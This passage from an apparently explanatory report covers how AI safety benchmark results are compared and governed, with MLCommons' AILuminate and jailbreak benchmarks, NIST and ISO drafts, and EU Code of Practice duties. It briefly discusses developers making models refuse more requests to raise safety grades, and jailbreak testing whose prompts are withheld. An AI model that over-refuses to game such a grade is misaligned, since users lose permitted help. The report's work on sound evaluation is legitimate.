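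The published rates are 6% for model A and 22.5% for model B, so B seems to break the policy almost four times as often. Dividing each rate by the reference model's rate on the same test gives 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, which means B breaks the policy only 1.5 times as often. This second figure is correct if developer B's test is simply harder, because model A's rate is then two-thirds of model B's on both tests.

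The method fails if the tests rank the models differently. Developer B's test might have many more self-harm prompts, which model A handles badly. Model A would then have a rate of 27% on that test, and model B would be safer there. The four published figures are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which one applies.

OpenAI's results for gpt-oss show that this can easily happen. GPT-4o tied for the best self-harm score on the company's older test set and came last on the newer one. It also could not have served as a reference on the older set, because its violation rate there was zero and dividing by zero is undefined.

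A second reference model, from a different family, can reveal some of these failures. Suppose its rate is 8% on developer A's test and 28% on developer B's. That is two-thirds of the first reference model's rate on A's test but nearly the same as its rate on B's, so the tests must differ in more than difficulty. Matching ratios would have been encouraging, but models A and B could still have ranked in opposite orders on the two tests.

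Dividing by the reference rate also adds sampling error. With 400 prompts in each test, dividing A's ratio by B's gives 0.67, with a 95% interval of about 0.39 to 1.13 if the four rates are independent. The interval includes 1, so the data don't reliably show which model is safer, even when both tests rank them in the same order. Each developer would need about 700 prompts for the interval to exclude 1.

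An outside test that gives every model the same prompts avoids this problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to score every model the same way, but allows prompts and settings to vary when the test's purpose requires it. Even a well-run test can't establish how the models would rank on requests it leaves out.

### Choosing models, giving notice and paying for the test

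An outside tester needs rules that stop it, or the companies it tests, from shaping the results. MLCommons has published many of its own.

According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the organisation chose the developers of greatest public interest for the first full release and worked with them to pick models. It also gave sponsors the option to appear in the public results. A sponsor is more likely to take part when it expects a good grade.

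MLCommons' later jailbreak benchmark chose models by ranking their monthly downloads, using dated copies of the statistics, so an outsider with those copies could check the selection. But two of the ten selected models dropped out because the hosting company changed what it offered. Monthly downloads also favour established models over new releases, which customers may know least about.

Maple and colleagues report that MLCommons gave the developers 14 days' notice. When MLCommons announced its first policy on which models to test, it described balancing notice and a practice test for developers against keeping results current and broad. Notice gives a developer time to warn about a wrong chat template or a faulty hosted copy. It could also give the developer of a hosted model time to add a filter aimed at the test. That risk is lower with open-weight models if the tester downloads the weights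 before giving notice and runs that copy.

The developers of the eight models in the jailbreak benchmark could block publication only if their licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none of those documents did. A general right to decline publication after seeing the results would make the published results misleading. If ten models had violation rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, up to 20%, the average would be 11%. If developers withdrew the five worst models, the published average would be 6%. A tester that allows withdrawals should therefore name the withdrawn models.

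Funding creates a similar conflict of interest. Employees of AI companies help develop MLCommons' tests, and one of Maple's co-authors works at Google DeepMind, which matters because two of the eight tested models are Google's. MLCommons replies that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that it defines tests through an open process, and that several outside suppliers write the prompts. These are reasonable protections, and the download rule limits anyone's influence over which models appear. Testers should also disclose their funders publicly and set fees that don't depend on the result.

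### Secret prompts, versions and auditors

A tester can use both public prompts, which outsiders can check for mistakes, and secret prompts, which are harder for developers to train on. MLCommons does this for AILuminate, with a public practice set and a secret official set. It balanced the two sets so that a model should score about the same on each. A much better score on the practice set would therefore suggest that the developer had trained on those prompts.

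For the jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues published the types of attack, the scoring rubric, the rules for what counts as a violation and the judge's error rates. They withheld the attack prompts, templates and code, as well as the names of the models that make up the judge, so that developers couldn't tune their models to the benchmark. The secrecy is only partial, because the underlying requests came from the public practice set. MLCommons plans to use hidden requests in the next version.

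Testers can keep their prompts secret more easily with an open-weight model, because they can run the model on their own machines, whereas every prompt to a closed model goes to the company that hosts it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme to test models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that process both images and text.

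MLCommons also withheld each model's results by type of harm, although child-safety experts had said that such results for child sexual exploitation would be valuable to organisations that respond to it. MLCommons had decided to publish results this sensitive only with margins of error, and it couldn't yet calculate margins that accounted for the judge's mistakes. Withholding the results was sound with only 24 requests per category, but it leaves customers unable to compare models on the harm that concerns them most.

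A tester has to replace prompts and improve its judge, so each result needs the test's version number. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* permit comparisons only between official results from the same benchmark, version and language. MLCommons even treats a model with a new system prompt as a different system. To connect two versions of a test, the tester can run several old models on both, which is easy if their weights are still available. This method has the same weakness as a shared reference model, since the new version may rank other models differently.

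Someone outside the testing organisation should be able to check secret test material. MLCommons keeps the prompts, responses, settings, human labels and scoring records for authorized auditors and trusted researchers. So far, this access has included a member organisation's review of the attack code. A stronger check would let an auditor with no ties to MLCommons or the developers pick random prompts, rerun them and publish the findings. Before the test begins, the tester could also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, which is a short code that changes if the file changes. An auditor could then confirm that nobody altered the prompts after seeing the results.

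Auditors check the test, but outsiders may also find model flaws that no test covers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes standard forms for reporting such flaws and agreed rules for the researchers who look for them.

### Objections to a common test

A common test could impose one organisation's values on everyone and mark legitimate choices as failures, because countries have different laws and a novel-writing tool should allow scenes that a homework helper should refuse. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST method that helps organisations design their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

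Testers can partly solve this by describing each response first and deciding separately whether it breaks a policy. MLCommons' judge gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much it helps someone carry it out. For most categories, a 2 on either score is a violation. Suppose 40 of 1,000 responses have at least one 2, and another 60 have a highest score of 1. The violation rate is 4% under MLCommons' rule and 10% under a stricter policy that also forbids scores of 1. Both rates come from the same scores, so each country or company could apply its own rule. But this doesn't work for harms the test never covered, such as insults to a monarch in a country that bans them.

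A single grade could also give developers a reason to train for the test if customers buy based on it. The easiest way to raise the grade may be to make the model refuse more requests. AILuminate wouldn't detect this because, as MLCommons acknowledges, it doesn't measure usefulness. Hidden prompts don't help either if a developer makes its model refuse anything on a tested topic. Testers should therefore publish a false-refusal rate next to every safety grade.

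Secret tests also leave developers with grades they can't check. A developer with a poor grade on AILuminate's official test doesn't get a list of the failed prompts. It has good reason to want one, because the judge in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark wrongly flagged many safe responses in its calibration data. Developers can ask MLCommons about a score, but an independent appeal would be more convincing. If a reviewer relabelled 50 randomly chosen flagged responses and found 20 of them safe, the share of all flags that were wrong would be roughly 26% to 54% (95% confidence interval). That would show the tester that the grade needed correcting, without revealing any prompts to the developer.

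The objection about cost is strongest for universities and small companies, which may have no budget for lawyers, human labelling or a testing fee. A reporting requirement could discourage them from releasing anything. However, most entries in the Linden table cost almost nothing to fill in, and a small developer could label fewer answers and publish a wider interval. An outside tester can also download an open-weight model and test it at its own expense. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says it is an open question which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

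MLCommons offers a free AILuminate demo test that uses a tenth of its practice prompts, with Llama Guard as the judge. But its guidelines forbid anyone to publish the results of demo or practice tests. The ban makes sense because a developer could otherwise train on the public prompts and advertise the score. It also means a small developer without an official result can't publish any AILuminate figure. MLCommons could allow practice results under a separate name, with a warning that the prompts are public.

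### Standards and guidance

No finished international standard yet specifies how developers should report these four metrics. The closest is ISO/IEC 42119-8, a planned technical specification for testing systems that take text prompts and produce text. Singapore proposed it to make test results easier to reproduce and compare, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. The *Artificial intelligence* page of DIN, Germany's standards body, lists the project's start date as September 12, 2025.

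ISO lists its specification *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* as under development, with a working group draft. It will cover safety as part of quality, methods including red teaming, the interpretation of results, and documentation. MLCommons has contributed advice on how much to disclose about attacks. Developers can't claim to comply with the specification until ISO publishes it.

NIST's guidance, NIST AI 800-2, is also a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public version in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The practices are voluntary and cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual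 test items as well as averages, and qualify their claims. The draft treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice.

This draft and the International Network's guidance both focus on what models can do rather than what they refuse to do. The draft says many of its practices also apply to other behaviour, such as robustness, while the Network's guidance explicitly excludes refusal tests and red teaming. Developers can use the advice on settings, judges and uncertainty, but neither document provides a standard definition of a false refusal or a standard limit on the number of responses in a jailbreak test.

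### Legal duties for open models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. They have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement. A voluntary code of practice offers developers one way to comply, though they may show compliance by other means. Its three chapters treat open models differently:

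- **Transparency:** a model is exempt if it has a qualifying free and open-source licence and doesn't pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful models. This is how Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the exemption, which follows the Act itself. Downloadable weights alone aren't enough, so a restrictive licence may rule a model out.
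- **Copyright:** the same draft applies this chapter to every general-purpose model. In the final code, developers of open-source models must warn users in the documentation not to infringe copyright, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.
- **Safety and security:** this chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and open weights don't exempt them.

Many smaller open-weight models have no safety-testing duties under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. For models with systemic risk, the code requires evaluations that are reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it. Developers that sign the code must also have independent evaluators test these models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions from this independent testing, which apply when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that its model is "similarly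 safe" to one that already complies.

Whether a model is "similarly safe" depends partly on whether it performs comparably on benchmarks, so a flawed comparison could excuse a developer from outside testing. The code also asks developers to estimate how likely and severe each systemic risk is, but they could do that without publishing a violation rate for hate speech or any false-refusal rate. Customers who want those figures will still have to ask for them or run the tests themselves.
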